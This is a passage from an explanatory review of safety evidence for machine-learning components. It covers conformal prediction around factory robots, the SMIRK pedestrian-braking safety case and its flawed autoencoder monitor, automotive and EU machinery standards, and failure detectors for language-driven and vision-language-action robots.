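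Conformal prediction then turns each error estimate into the radius of a sphere, which is larger for more uncertain joints. The score for a past prediction is its actual error divided by the largest standard deviation the network predicted for it. If 99.99% of the scores are below 6, for example, a joint with a predicted standard deviation of 2 centimetres gets a sphere with a radius of 12 centimetres.

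Before each movement, a program called SARA shield checks whether the arm could make the movement and then stop without touching any region a person might occupy. If not, the arm follows the last plan that passed the check, which ends in a stop. The usual version assumes that people can move in any direction at up to 2 metres per second.

The researchers tested the predictions on Human3.6M, a public dataset of recorded human motion. They trained the networks on five people, calibrated the spheres on half the recordings of a sixth, and tested them on a seventh. The table compares their method with three alternatives. A prediction fails if any joint leaves its sphere at any of the ten predicted moments.

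| Method | Joint positions outside their sphere | Predictions that fail | Median volume | Dangerous failures per hour (upper bound) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assumed speed of 2 m/s | 0.0005% | 0.29% | 0.686 m³ | 1.6 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Conformal, separate score for each joint and moment | 0.016% | 1.3% | 0.090 m³ | 9.5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Conformal, one score for the whole prediction | 0.0001% | 0.05% | 0.413 m³ | 1.9 × 10⁻⁸ |
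| Gaussian spheres without calibration | 0.68% | 18% | 0.011 m³ | 1.6 × 10⁻² |

The main method, with separate scores, reduced the median volume by a factor of 7.6 and stayed just inside the range for performance level d. Trusting the network's own error estimates and assuming a Gaussian distribution gave a failure bound about 17,000 times as high. This strongly supports calibrating the spheres on real errors.

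The version with a single score deserves more attention than the paper gives it. Its median volume was 40% smaller than that of the fixed-speed model, and its failure bound was eight times lower. However, it produces very large regions when the network is uncertain. The largest 5% exceeded 6.4 cubic metres, compared with 3.2 for the fixed-speed model, so the robot would sometimes stop unnecessarily.

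The researchers calculated the hourly figures by placing the failed predictions at random positions around a simulated robot and counting how often the arm hit the person after the program had approved the movement. With the main method, it did so 4 times in 265 billion placements. The program checks the robot's plan 900,000 times an hour. Multiplying the number of checks by the two observed failure rates gives about 1.8 × 10⁻⁷ dangerous failures per hour. Allowing for chance at 99.999% confidence raises this to 9.5 × 10⁻⁷.

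The 265 billion placements are weaker evidence than they seem because they reuse 436 failed predictions from recordings of one person, each about 600 million times. The simulation varies where the robot might be when a known failure occurs, but it cannot reveal a kind of failure that this person's recordings do not contain. The researchers also removed every recording in which a body part moved faster than 2 metres per second.

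Even on this test, 0.016% of joint positions fell outside their spheres, above the calibration limit of 0.01%, probably because the spheres were based on one person's movements and the test used another's. Thumm and colleagues also assumed that a worker is in the robot's path for 2.3 minutes an hour. If a job required 23 minutes, the bound would rise roughly tenfold, well outside level d.

The system includes a monitor for unfamiliar inputs, which replaces a suspect pose with an earlier prediction. This cut the number of interruptions by 24% but did little for safety in this test. The monitor caught only 2 of the 436 failures, most of which occurred on inputs it classified as ordinary.

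Thumm and colleagues say that their hourly figure is necessary for level d but not sufficient. The system has one channel and no redundant hardware, and ISO 13849 also requires protection against software faults. The system is also slower than its cameras, with a median computing time of 66 milliseconds on a powerful graphics card, while a new image arrives every 40 milliseconds. In trials with a real Franka arm, the robot always stopped before the person could reach it, but Thumm and colleagues do not report how many trials they ran.

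### Certified scanners and 3D cameras

A certified safety scanner measures the distance to whatever reflects its beam and does not need to recognise a person. Himmelsbach and colleagues list laser scanners, the SafetyEYE camera system and pressure-sensitive floors as established products, but criticise them for responding to a passing transport vehicle as they would to a worker. This causes needless stops, but it also makes the systems less likely to miss someone because of unusual clothing or an odd posture.

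A scanner typically monitors a single flat layer near the floor, so a worker can lean over the edge of the field without being detected. For such fields, ISO 13855, the standard on placing protective equipment, sets the intrusion allowance C at 0.85 metres or more, which would raise the protective distance in the earlier example from 1.68 to 2.32 metres. A 3D safety camera monitors a volume and can detect an outstretched arm, which makes it a closer alternative to the learned systems than a scanner is. Neither Bricher and Müller nor Thumm and colleagues tested such a camera.

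Bajrami and colleagues used learned detection but still relied on the scanner for safety. Over several shifts, their camera recorded where people walked around the two factory cells. Software then replayed these paths against several possible protective fields. A larger field lets the robot move faster but causes more stops when people pass by. The software recommended the field with the lowest expected loss of production time.

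In one cell, this reduced the protective distance from 1.744 to 1.435 metres. Productivity rose by 9% on average across the two cells. A safety engineer reviewed each proposal, and the new field still had to satisfy the distance formula. If the camera overlooked someone, the recommendation might be less efficient, but the scanner would still stop the robot. The companies allowed the installation only on this condition. Even so, the researchers could not find a third company to take part, partly because any change to an approved cell requires a new risk assessment.

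*Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing (2026)* describes the riskier arrangement, in which a neural network itself controls when a factory robot slows or stops. The robot slows to 70% of its normal speed when something enters a zone extending 0.3 to 0.6 metres beyond the worktable, and stops when something enters the working area. Someone walking at 1.6 metres per second crosses the outer zone in 0.2 to 0.4 seconds, less time than the longest delay of some of Bricher and Müller's networks. The paper calls the monitor a research prototype and leaves certification to future work.

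### The EU Machinery Regulation

In the European Union, a manufacturer who wants to sell a learned safety component will have to meet the Machinery Regulation, Regulation (EU) 2023/1230. A Northern Ireland Assembly document confirms that it applies from 20 January 2027, when it replaces the Machinery Directive of 2006. Nemko's *EU Machinery Regulation*, a guide from a certification company, notes that the new definition of safety components explicitly includes software.

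The regulation's list of highest-risk products includes safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that use machine learning. An independent body must assess these components before sale. It is debatable whether the wording covers networks that stop learning before sale. If a control system has self-evolving behaviour, the machine must also stay within its defined task and space, allow people to correct it at any time, and keep data on safety-related decisions for a year.

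A July 2026 amendment, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), changed how these rules fit with the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. It left the start date and the list of highest-risk products unchanged. According to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), the Machinery Regulation becomes the main framework for AI that performs a safety function in a machine. The European Commission must add requirements to it that reflect the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems and that apply by 2 August 2028. In the meantime, high-risk AI in machinery that complies with the relevant standards under the AI Act is presumed to meet the regulation's requirements for such systems.

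Social Europe's *Simpler AI rules must not mean weaker safety for Europe's workers* calls this period a two-year limbo and objects that standards cannot replace legal protections. The criticism has merit for the AI-specific duties, but the Machinery Regulation's general safety requirements and independent assessments will apply from January 2027. IBF Solutions, a consultancy, reported that some industry representatives had also asked to postpone certain of these requirements, for control systems, until December 2027 because the supporting standards were late.

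The amendment also narrowed the AI Act's definition of a safety component. An AI system now counts as one only if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, which excludes systems meant solely to improve performance. The camera that Bajrami and colleagues used to recommend a more productive field would probably not qualify, but a system like Thumm and colleagues', which determines whether the arm may move, would.

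## A safety case for an emergency braking system

A developer who wants approval for a learned safety component needs a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough for a stated use. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) presents what Borg, Henriksson and colleagues believe is the first complete and open safety case for a neural network in a driver-assistance system. SMIRK is a pedestrian emergency braking system that Swedish researchers and engineering companies built in a driving simulator. Its developers warn against using it in a real vehicle.

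SMIRK has a deliberately easy operational design domain. The system works on single-lane country roads in clear daylight, at up to 70 km/h, with no other traffic and at most one pedestrian, who stands upright or moves in a straight line.

SMIRK uses radar to track objects ahead of the car. If the car would hit one within four seconds, the software sends the latest camera image to a neural network that looks for a pedestrian. When the network finds one, an out-of-distribution monitor checks whether the object resembles the training data, and a few simple rules check that the detection is physically plausible. SMIRK brakes at full force only if the detection passes every check.

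### From hazards to numbers

At a workshop, the project's partners identified two hazards. SMIRK might miss a pedestrian, or it might brake for something else, which the developers call ghost braking. They rated a missed pedestrian as more severe but easier to control, because the driver can still brake, whereas a driver cannot counteract sudden full braking.

SMIRK's top-level requirement is to brake if and only if a collision with a pedestrian is imminent. The developers turned the "if" into a requirement to recognise pedestrians whenever the radar indicates a collision less than four seconds away, and the "only if" into a requirement to reject objects that do not resemble the training data. They then set numerical limits for the network.

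| Requirement | Limit | Detector alone | Detector with monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct detections within 80 m | at least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Missed pedestrians within 50 m | at most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False detections per image within 80 m | at most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Sequences of five images with two or more misses, within 80 m | at most 1% (3% in the tests) | 0.13% | 2.3% |

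The results come from the final verification data. SMIRK also had to locate pedestrians to within 50 centimetres and process ten images a second. The largest position error was 12.8 centimetres, and the slowest image took 52 milliseconds to process.

Borg and colleagues conclude that SMIRK meets all its requirements, but the last row of the table casts doubt on this. The written requirement is that 99% of sequences contain no more than one miss, which allows 1% to fail. The test reports use a limit of 3%. With the monitor on, 2.3% of sequences failed, so SMIRK meets that limit but not the written requirement.

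The developers also set the limits without working out how often the network could miss a pedestrian before collisions exceeded a tolerable number. They took the 93% from an example in AMLAS, the University of York's guidance on safety cases for machine learning, which they followed throughout, and adapted the other limits from earlier research.

The developers chose the detector's confidence threshold, 0.448, to meet the limit on false detections. The safety case includes no calibration test, so a score of 0.448 does not mean a 44.8% chance that the object is a pedestrian.

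### How the monitor works

The monitor is an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses an image and then reconstructs it. SMIRK's version crops the image to the detected object, stretches the crop to a standard shape and reduces about 30,700 pixel values to 1,024 numbers. The second half of the network reconstructs the crop from those numbers. Because the autoencoder was trained on the development images, it should reconstruct a familiar pedestrian well and an unfamiliar object badly.

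SMIRK measures how unfamiliar an object is by the mean squared error, the average squared difference between the original pixels and the rebuilt ones. It rejects the object if this error exceeds 0.004. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, that corresponds to a typical difference of about 6% of the brightness range.

The developers set the threshold so that the number of validation images the monitor rejected roughly matched the number that contained unfamiliar objects. The only such object in the development data was a cylinder, which appeared in 0.23% of the images, or about 64 of the 27,843 used for validation. The threshold therefore depends on how many images of cylinders the developers happened to include, rather than on how many pedestrians SMIRK can safely reject.

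At close range, the autoencoder could not reliably distinguish cylinders from people, probably because few training images showed pedestrians that near, so the developers switched it off for objects less than 10 metres away. An earlier version that examined the whole camera image showed promise at recognising nightfall or heavy fog, but the background outweighed the differences between a pedestrian and a cylinder.

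If the monitor rejects an object, SMIRK does not brake and leaves the driver to respond. It keeps ignoring that object even if it looks familiar in later images. This makes sense for a cone that briefly resembles a person, but one false rejection can stop SMIRK from braking for a real pedestrian for the rest of the approach.

The monitor runs only after the detector has found a pedestrian, so it can prevent ghost braking but cannot recover a pedestrian the detector has missed. Each real pedestrian it wrongly rejects adds to the misses.

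### The construction worker

The simulator included eight human figures and five simple shapes. The developers trained the networks on a casually dressed man, a businessman, a woman in business-casual clothes and a cylinder. They reserved a businesswoman, a child, a construction worker, a cube and a pyramid for verification. Engineers who had not developed the networks carried out the verification on 208,884 images.

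The detector alone produced twice the permitted rate of false detections. The monitor rejected every cube and pyramid that the detector had mistaken for a person, as its designers intended, but it also rejected 2,762 correct detections of pedestrians, all within 50 metres of the car.

The construction worker accounts for 92% of the false rejections. He was the only man in the verification data, and the number of missed images of men rose from 54 without the monitor to 2,600 with it. The businesswoman appeared in almost the same number of images and was missed in 87 of them. A likely explanation is that the autoencoder had never learned to reconstruct work clothes.

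SMIRK is required to identify pedestrians irrespective of their appearance, but this requirement has no numerical threshold. The system missed the construction worker in 30 times as many images as the businesswoman. Within 50 metres, it missed him in about 9% of images, which is above the 7% limit. SMIRK still passed because the limit applies to the average over all three pedestrian figures, which was 3.2%. The developers' log of known weaknesses includes pedestrians at the edge of the image and distant children, but not the construction worker.

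The detector most often missed pedestrians who were entering or leaving the picture. It missed 16% of them, and adding the monitor raised this to 22%. Children were harder to detect mainly beyond 80 metres, which is outside the range of the requirements. Within 50 metres, SMIRK with the monitor missed children in 0.8% of images.

The timing of the misses also matters, because consecutive misses leave the car without a detection for longer. With the monitor, SMIRK missed about 2% of images of pedestrians within 80 metres. If those misses were scattered at random, about 0.4% of five-image sequences would contain two or more. The actual figure was 2.3%, so the misses came in runs.

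The developers also tested the whole system in 25 scenarios with pedestrians and 13 with shapes, chosen to cover every pair of conditions such as distance and walking speed. SMIRK braked in all 25 pedestrian scenarios, including the four with the construction worker, and in none of those with shapes. It avoided a collision in 23 of the 25. In one of the other two, braking cut the car's speed from 11 to 3.1 metres per second before impact.

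In the remaining collision, a pedestrian ran towards the car from 20 metres away. The car was travelling at 16 metres per second and hit her at 15.99. Full braking in the second or so before impact could have cut its speed by several metres per second. Borg and colleagues report that SMIRK braked but barely slowed the car, and they do not explain why.

These scenarios are better evidence than single images because they show what the car does. Yet even if they were a random sample of real encounters, 25 successes would be compatible with the car failing to brake in 11% of such encounters. The team repeated the scenarios with small random changes, and the car succeeded again, but the figures and shapes were the same. Borg and colleagues acknowledge that a simulator particularly limits the variety of non-pedestrian objects, since nothing appears on the road unless someone adds it.

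### When a rejection is dangerous

When a safety monitor raises an alarm, engineers usually expect it to move the machine to a safer state. When SMIRK's monitor raises an alarm, the car continues driving normally, which is safe if the object is a traffic cone but dangerous if it is a person. Uber made a similar trade-off in Tempe when it delayed emergency braking to avoid false alarms.

Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*, warn that handing control back to a driver can be hazardous when a fast reaction is needed. SMIRK leaves the driver less than four seconds to react, and it has no display or sound to tell the driver that it has decided not to brake.

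The rule that a rejected object stays rejected makes this worse. Four seconds at ten images a second gives up to 40 images. If the monitor wrongly rejected 3% of them, independently, there would be a 70% chance of at least one rejection during the approach. The true chance would be lower because the misses came in runs, but Borg and colleagues report misses per image, not per approach.

About nine in ten of the detections that the monitor removed within 80 metres were real pedestrians, partly because 97% of the test images contained a pedestrian. If there had been equal numbers of pedestrians and shapes, with the same error rates, about a quarter of the removed detections would still have been pedestrians. A planner that compared expected losses would probably brake, or at least slow down, for an object with a one-in-four chance of being a person, but it cannot make that comparison from the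 monitor's yes-or-no output.

Ferreira and colleagues also argue that monitors should be judged by how well they identify wrong predictions, rather than unfamiliar inputs. A detector may recognise a person in unfamiliar clothes and miss one who looks like the training examples. The construction worker's clothes were unfamiliar, for example, but the detector alone missed him in fewer than 0.1% of images. The monitor in the factory system of Thumm and colleagues also did badly at identifying wrong predictions.

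Another weakness of the autoencoder is that it is separate from the detector. Two networks trained on the same images may learn different features, so a poor reconstruction of an object is only indirect evidence that the detector is wrong. Ferreira and colleagues describe alternatives that compare the detector's output with data from another sensor, such as a lidar or a second camera. A second camera can reveal a pedestrian that the first one missed, which SMIRK's monitor cannot do.

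### What the standards require

Four documents bear on a system like SMIRK or its driverless successors. None of them requires a neural network to estimate its own uncertainty.

| Document | What it covers | Example from SMIRK | Uncertainty estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | harm caused by faults | a bug blocks the brake signal | silent, but a monitor can serve as a safety mechanism |
| ISO 21448 | harm without a fault | the monitor rejects a construction worker | permitted as evidence |
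| ISO/PAS 8800 | AI components in road vehicles | the training data lack work clothes | encouraged, with no set method |
| UL 4600 | safety cases for fully autonomous vehicles | outside its scope | permitted as evidence |

ISO 26262 is the car industry's counterpart to the machinery standard on control-system failures. Under it, engineers rate each hazard by how severe it is, how often it can arise and how easily a driver can control it, and the rating determines how strict the safety measures must be. *Taming Silent Failures* (2025) argues that a monitor can serve as one of these measures if it detects enough of the AI component's failures and puts the vehicle in a safe state. SMIRK's monitor meets these conditions for ghost braking but not for missed pedestrians.

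ISO 21448 covers systems that cause harm even when they work as designed. Developers look for conditions that trigger dangerous behaviour, change the design where necessary, and then estimate how likely the system is to meet dangerous conditions that nobody has identified. Uncertainty estimates can help developers find the triggering conditions and judge how likely the unidentified ones are. SMIRK's developers used this process to derive their requirements while the standard was still a draft.

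ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO/PAS 8800, 2024) extends both standards to AI. It applies whether the AI performs the main function or acts as a safety mechanism, so it would cover both SMIRK's detector and its autoencoder. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025), a case study of battery-charge estimation, explains that engineers first have to decide which parts of a system ISO 26262 still covers. In SMIRK, those parts would include the brake signals and the conventional software that processes radar data.

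The specification has a clause on deriving safety requirements "to manage uncertainty". An August 2024 ISO draft also listed confidence calibration and uncertainty quantification in an annex of optional measures. But the published introduction says detailed requirements are not possible, because applications vary too much and the technology changes too fast. Each project has to build its own argument. ISO marked the document for revision in February 2026.

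UL 4600 requires a safety case built from explicit claims and lists points for developers to consider. The developer chooses the evidence, which can include uncertainty estimates. Nat Beuse, then head of safety at Uber's self-driving unit, told Mobility Engineering in *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard* that "you can't pick up UL 4600 and design a vehicle to it". The standard's scope, as listed by the American National Standards Institute, excludes questions about a human driver's vigilance and ability to take over. Those questions are central to SMIRK's safety case, which relies on the driver whenever the system does not brake.

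In *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving*, Werling, Faller and colleagues (2025) draw on experience at BMW to criticise the three ISO documents. They say that ISO 26262 calls for developers to fix every error they find, which is impossible for a perception system that will always miss something. ISO 21448 suggests dividing the acceptable risk for the whole vehicle into targets for its components, but is vague about how to do so. ISO/PAS 8800 takes these targets as given. Developers who don't have them may borrow a figure from elsewhere, as SMIRK's developers did with 93%.

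Werling and colleagues consider the problem less serious for systems that only assist a driver. Engineers can often set an acceptable failure rate for the whole vehicle and confirm it in road tests, because the driver handles most failures. This reasoning partly justifies SMIRK's lenient limits on missed pedestrians, but it does not apply to ghost braking, which the driver cannot correct.

### From component errors to vehicle risk

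Werling and colleagues describe a framework that supported the approval of BMW's Personal Pilot L3, which drives in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h while the driver looks away from the road. Under this framework, engineers list hazardous scenarios, design redundant components, estimate how often each component fails in each scenario, and simulate the whole system to calculate the remaining risk.

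They illustrate the method with invented figures for a car with a camera, a lidar and a radar. It brakes when at least two of them detect a pedestrian. In 1,000 encounters, the three sensors missed the pedestrian 0, 1 and 2 times. The estimated chance that a sensor misses the next one is

(misses + 1) / (encounters + 2)

which gives 1, 2 and 3 in 1,002. The added numbers account for epistemic uncertainty, so a sensor with a perfect record still has an estimated failure rate above zero. If the sensors fail independently, the chance that at least two miss the pedestrian is

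p₁p₂ + p₁p₃ + p₂p₃ − 2p₁p₂p₃

or about 1.1 in 100,000. Testing the car as a whole would take about 100,000 encounters without a failure to reach the same estimate, a hundred times as many.

We can convert this figure into a rate per hour. If a pedestrian walks into the car's lane once in 1,000 hours of driving, the car fails to brake for a pedestrian about once in 90 million hours. SMIRK, by contrast, brakes only if the radar, the detector and the monitor all agree, so each component's misses add to the total.

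The saving in test data depends on the sensors failing independently, as it did for the redundant sensors that Mobileye proposed. Suppose that heavy spray blinds two sensors at once in one encounter out of 10,000. The chance of failure becomes about 11 in 100,000, ten times the estimate, yet a sample of 1,000 encounters has a 90% chance of containing no such case. The BMW framework's separate analysis of failures that occur together is therefore as important as the estimates for individual sensors.

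Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, deal with another weakness, the possibility that the perception system makes more errors in a new place. Their method has three steps:

- Engineers record how often the perception system reports each wrong state, such as a wrong distance. They turn these counts into ranges of plausible error probabilities, which they combine with a known model of how the machine moves and is controlled.
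- A program called a model checker searches those ranges for the worst case and calculates β, an upper limit on the probability that the machine does something unsafe.
- Engineers collect data in the new environment and calculate 1 − γ, the probability that its error rates lie within the original ranges.

The result is a guarantee, with confidence 1 − γ, that the machine behaves safely in the new environment with probability at least 1 − β.

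For example, suppose a camera system overestimates the distance to a pedestrian in 20 of 1,000 images. The 95% range for its error rate is about 1.2 to 3.1%, and the model checker uses whichever value in that range is worst for safety. If the system then makes 20 errors in 1,000 images from a new city, there is about a 96% probability that its error rate there is within the range. That probability is close to zero if it makes 50 errors in 1,000 images, and only 49% if it makes 2 errors in 100, because 100 images are too few to estimate the rate precisely. A real model contains many such error rates, and all of them have to be within their ranges.

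This approach handles distribution shift more directly than the redundancy calculation does. It gives engineers a number that falls when conditions change, whereas a detector's calibration can deteriorate in fog without warning. But if the new error rates are outside the ranges, the guarantee no longer holds. If γ is 5%, the overall chance of unsafe behaviour could be 5% or more, however small β is. Getting γ small enough for a strict safety target would take an enormous amount of data from each new environment.

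BMW's framework led to an approved product, though its published example uses simplified numbers. Peper and colleagues tested their method on a simulated task of following waypoints and on a toy car that has to build up momentum to climb a hill. The method reliably distinguished familiar from changed conditions in both tests, but a road has far more possible states than either test.

In these examples, both methods use error rates that engineers measured by comparing the network's output with the truth, rather than the confidence that the network assigns to an individual image. Measured error rates are stronger evidence for a safety target because they do not depend on the network's confidence being accurate.

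### Evidence for the uncertainty estimate

A monitor is supposed to show when a detector cannot be trusted, but a safety case also needs evidence of when the monitor can be trusted. SMIRK's monitor is itself a neural network, trained on the same few figures as the detector. A second monitor that checked the first would need the same kind of evidence.

In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) argue that testing alone is not enough when a system requires very high confidence, and that engineers must also thoroughly understand how it works. Unfamiliar inputs are especially hard to test because nobody can collect a representative sample of situations the designers did not imagine. Ferreira and colleagues report that in an earlier comparison, also led by Ferreira, several monitoring methods that had done well in their original papers gave unsatisfactory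 results.

One response is to include these doubts in the safety case. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) wrote templates for safety arguments about autonomous systems, including systems with a safety monitor. The templates cover "defeaters", or reasons a claim might be false, and how much confidence each piece of evidence deserves. The 2024 draft of ISO/PAS 8800 similarly included examples of how to justify the assumptions, reasoning and evidence in an argument. For SMIRK, an obvious defeater is that the monitor may reject people whose clothes were missing from the training data. Writing this down would have prompted someone to look for the construction worker in the results, although listing defeaters would not have revealed a problem that nobody thought of.

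The estimate used in the BMW example gives a more quantitative answer. It adds to the failure rate when there are few tests, so weak evidence raises the calculated risk instead of leaving a hidden assumption. The number of tests required still depends on how much the safety case relies on the component. If two other sensors can trigger the brake, the monitor can be wrong fairly often. In SMIRK, a single wrong rejection can prevent braking, so the safety case needs much stronger evidence that the monitor is reliable.

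These replies stop the regress at something engineers can count, such as how often the monitor rejects a real pedestrian during an approach, but the counting is still hard. The roughly 69,000 verification images of the construction worker came from only 616 simulated scenarios, and images from the same scenario are not independent. Even if the monitor had never rejected him, 616 scenarios could show with 95% confidence only that it would fail in fewer than about 1 in 200 similar ones. That evidence would also be limited to one man in one set of clothes.

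## Robots run by language and vision-language-action models

SMIRK only decides whether to brake, but a robot that takes instructions in ordinary language has to work out what the person wants, choose an action and carry it out, and it can go wrong at each stage. Researchers first applied conformal prediction to the choice of action, in robots where a large language model picks the next step from a short list. Many newer robots have no such list because they run on vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and instructions directly into movements.

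### KnowNo and the two bowls

*Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) introduced KnowNo, a method that makes a robot ask a person for help when its language model is uncertain. The model reads a description of the scene and the instruction, then writes four possible next steps, labelled A to D. The software adds a fifth option, E, for "an option not listed here". It then prompts the model to pick the right option and records the probability the model assigns to each letter. Comparing letters instead of whole sentences avoids a bias, because a sentence's probability depends heavily on its length.

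Suppose someone tells the robot to place the bowl in the microwave, and the counter has a plastic bowl and a metal one. The model might give 50% to the plastic bowl, 42% to the metal one and a few per cent to each other option (these probabilities are invented). KnowNo keeps every option whose probability is above a threshold. If only one option is left, the robot carries it out, and otherwise it asks for help.

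The threshold comes from 400 scenarios in which a person has marked the correct option. For a target of 85%, the conformal rule described earlier would use the 60th lowest of the 400 probabilities the model gave to the correct options. Ren and colleagues wanted to be 99% sure that their calibration set was good enough to meet the target, so their formula lowers the threshold to about the 44th lowest.

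If that threshold is 10%, both bowls pass and the robot asks which one to use. If the person had asked for the plastic bowl, the model might have given it 96%, and the robot would have gone ahead without asking. The danger is that the model gives 93% to the metal bowl and 5% to the plastic one. Only the metal bowl then passes, so the robot puts it in the microwave without asking. The guarantee limits how often the correct option is left out, regardless of whether the mistake starts a fire or puts an apple in the wrong bin.

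### Tests on real robots

In one test, a robot arm sorted three toy food items according to a simulated person's tastes, but the language model was given only some of those tastes. In another, a mobile robot in an office kitchen handled instructions like the one about the bowl.

| | Sorting arm | Kitchen robot |
|---|---|---|
| Target | 75% | 85% |
| Correct plan | 76% | 87% |
| Task completed | 74% | 76% |
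| Task completed without help | 38% | 51% |
| Trials in which the robot asked for help | 92% | 67% |

The arm came close to its target success rate, although 50 trials are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 60 to 85%. It did so by asking for help in nearly every trial. It asked at 58% of the steps, which gives a 93% chance of at least one question per trial if sorting three items takes three steps. With a simpler rule, which adds options until their combined probability reaches a set level, the arm had a similar success rate and asked in every trial. The arm therefore asked fewer questions with KnowNo, but someone still had to be available almost all the time.

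The kitchen robot missed its target for completed tasks, although it met its target for correct plans. In about one trial in nine, it had a correct plan but failed to carry it out, and the guarantee does not cover such failures.

Ren and colleagues also tested a different language model, GPT-3.5, without the physical robot. It was biased towards options D and E, but 87% of its plans were correct because it triggered a request for help in 86% of cases. Conformal prediction makes up for a weaker model by triggering more requests for help. All the models in these tests are long outdated, and a current one would probably rule out the metal bowl by itself. But no model can work out a preference that nobody has stated, so some questions would still be needed.

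The guarantee depends on four assumptions:

- The text given to the language model describes the scene correctly. If the object detector overlooks the plastic bowl, the model has no reason to suggest it.
- The robot can carry out the step it chooses.
- The person who helps gives the right answer.
- New scenarios come from the same conditions as the 400 used for calibration. The researchers generated both from the same distribution. For a robot in a home, someone would have to label scenarios from that home, which took the researchers an hour and a half for single decisions and four hours for sequences.

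### Why continuous movements are harder

A vision-language-action model typically outputs a short burst of movement, processes new camera images, and then outputs the next burst. In one of the benchmarks below, each burst consists of eight commands and lasts 0.4 seconds. The model does not choose from a list of options that could each be scored. Two different paths around a cup may both be fine, so a wide spread of possible movements does not necessarily mean that the model is failing. A bad movement may also be harmless if the next one corrects it.

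Flagging unfamiliar inputs is also harder than it was for SMIRK, whose developers knew exactly which figures were in the training data. Sinha, Dixit and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots*, point out that robot developers can rarely inspect the data behind the large models they build on. They ask what "out of distribution" would mean for a model trained on the internet. They also rule out ensembles, the best-rated method in the earlier comparisons, as needing too much computation at this scale.

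Researchers have mostly turned to the easier question of whether the robot is about to fail at its task. They record many successful and failed attempts, look for a signal that differs between them, and set an alarm threshold. Such alarms are needed because, according to *SAFE* (Gu, Ju and colleagues, 2025), vision-language-action models succeeded in 80 to 90% of attempts at familiar tasks but only 30 to 60% at new ones.

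### A failure score from the model's internal features

SAFE reads the numbers in the last layer of the vision-language-action model, just before the model converts them into movements. A small extra network turns these numbers into a failure score at each step. Gu and colleagues trained this network on successful and failed attempts at several tasks, labelling every step of a failed attempt as a failure. The alarm threshold varies during an attempt. Conformal prediction sets it from successful attempts, so that a chosen share of new successes, such as 85%, should never trigger the alarm.

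Gu and colleagues compared SAFE with several other signals on three robot models in simulation and on a real Franka arm. The arm attempted 13 tasks, such as closing a drawer or putting a lid on a pot, with 30 successes and 30 failures for each. They held out three tasks at a time as unseen. The table shows how often a failed attempt received a higher score than a successful one, so guessing would give 50%.

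| Signal | Simulation, unseen tasks | Real arm, seen tasks | Real arm, unseen tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest probability among the model's output tokens | 62% | 54% | 49% |
| Disagreement between successive movement plans | 74% | 45% | 38% |
| Unfamiliarity of the internal features | 71% | 64% | 52% |
| Distance to features from past successes and failures | 70% | 80% | 60% |
| SAFE's learned score | 78% | 87% | 64% |

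The simulation averages in the first two rows leave out models to which the signal does not apply. The third row uses the best method from FAIL-Detect, a 2025 comparison by Xu and colleagues. There, the method learned only from successful attempts and treated anything unusual as a likely failure, which worked well for robots trained on a single task. Gu and colleagues also gave it examples of failures, but it was hardly better than guessing on new tasks with the real arm. A general-purpose robot can often handle unfamiliar situations, so unfamiliarity is a poor sign of failure.

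The robot model's own output probabilities did no better. SAFE's score clearly contains more information, but its performance on the real arm fell from 87% on seen tasks to 64% on unseen ones. Its 4-point lead over the simple distance rule is also smaller than the typical variation between different choices of unseen tasks.

SAFE often raised the alarm before a person watching the video would have stepped in. With one robot model in simulation, it flagged 40% of the failures after the first step. The robot had hardly moved by then, so the alarm probably reflected how difficult the task or starting position looked, rather than a mistake by the robot. Such an early alarm could let the robot decline the task, but judging difficulty in advance is a different ability from noticing that a grasp is slipping.

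The limit on false alarms also failed to hold in three of the five settings, where successful attempts at unseen tasks triggered the alarm more often than the chosen rate.

### Learning from the moments before a failure

A failure detector is of little use if it raises the alarm only after the robot has dropped a glass. Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* that a detector trained on whole failed attempts mostly learns what failure looks like afterwards. Their detector, VLA-TuG, also uses the robot model's internal features, but it is trained only on the part of each failed attempt before things went wrong. Google's Gemini model marked when things went wrong in each video, so those times are estimates.

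The researchers counted a failure as detected early if the alarm came no later than the marked moment. They averaged the share of early detections over false-alarm rates from 0 to 40%. On this measure, a detector that raised alarms at random at the start of an attempt would score 20%. They rebuilt SAFE for comparison, and the table shows whichever of its two versions performed better on average.

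| Test | SAFE, seen tasks | SAFE, unseen tasks | VLA-TuG, seen tasks | VLA-TuG, unseen tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation, new tasks | 65% | 40% | 68% | 40% |
| Simulation, new combinations of skill and objects | 65% | 41% | 67% | 47% |
| Simulation, new skills | 63% | 30% | 68% | 39% |
| Real arm, new tasks | 45% | 25% | 48% | 26% |

VLA-TuG's advantage in simulation was largest when the robot attempted an entirely new kind of action. Its score for these new skills fell from 39% to 22% when the researchers trained it with every step of a failed attempt labelled as a failure, as in SAFE.

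On the real robot arm, the detectors SAFE and VLA-TuG were both only slightly better than random alarms when the task was new. The test covered 399 attempts at eight tabletop tasks, and results varied widely from task to task. When the researchers marked each failure one second later, SAFE overtook VLA-TuG.

The measure also gives little information about how much time remains to act. An alarm at the moment of failure counts as early. In the main simulation benchmark, an alarm one step sooner gives the robot 0.4 seconds, which is how long the factory arm in the earlier example needed to brake from 1 metre per second.

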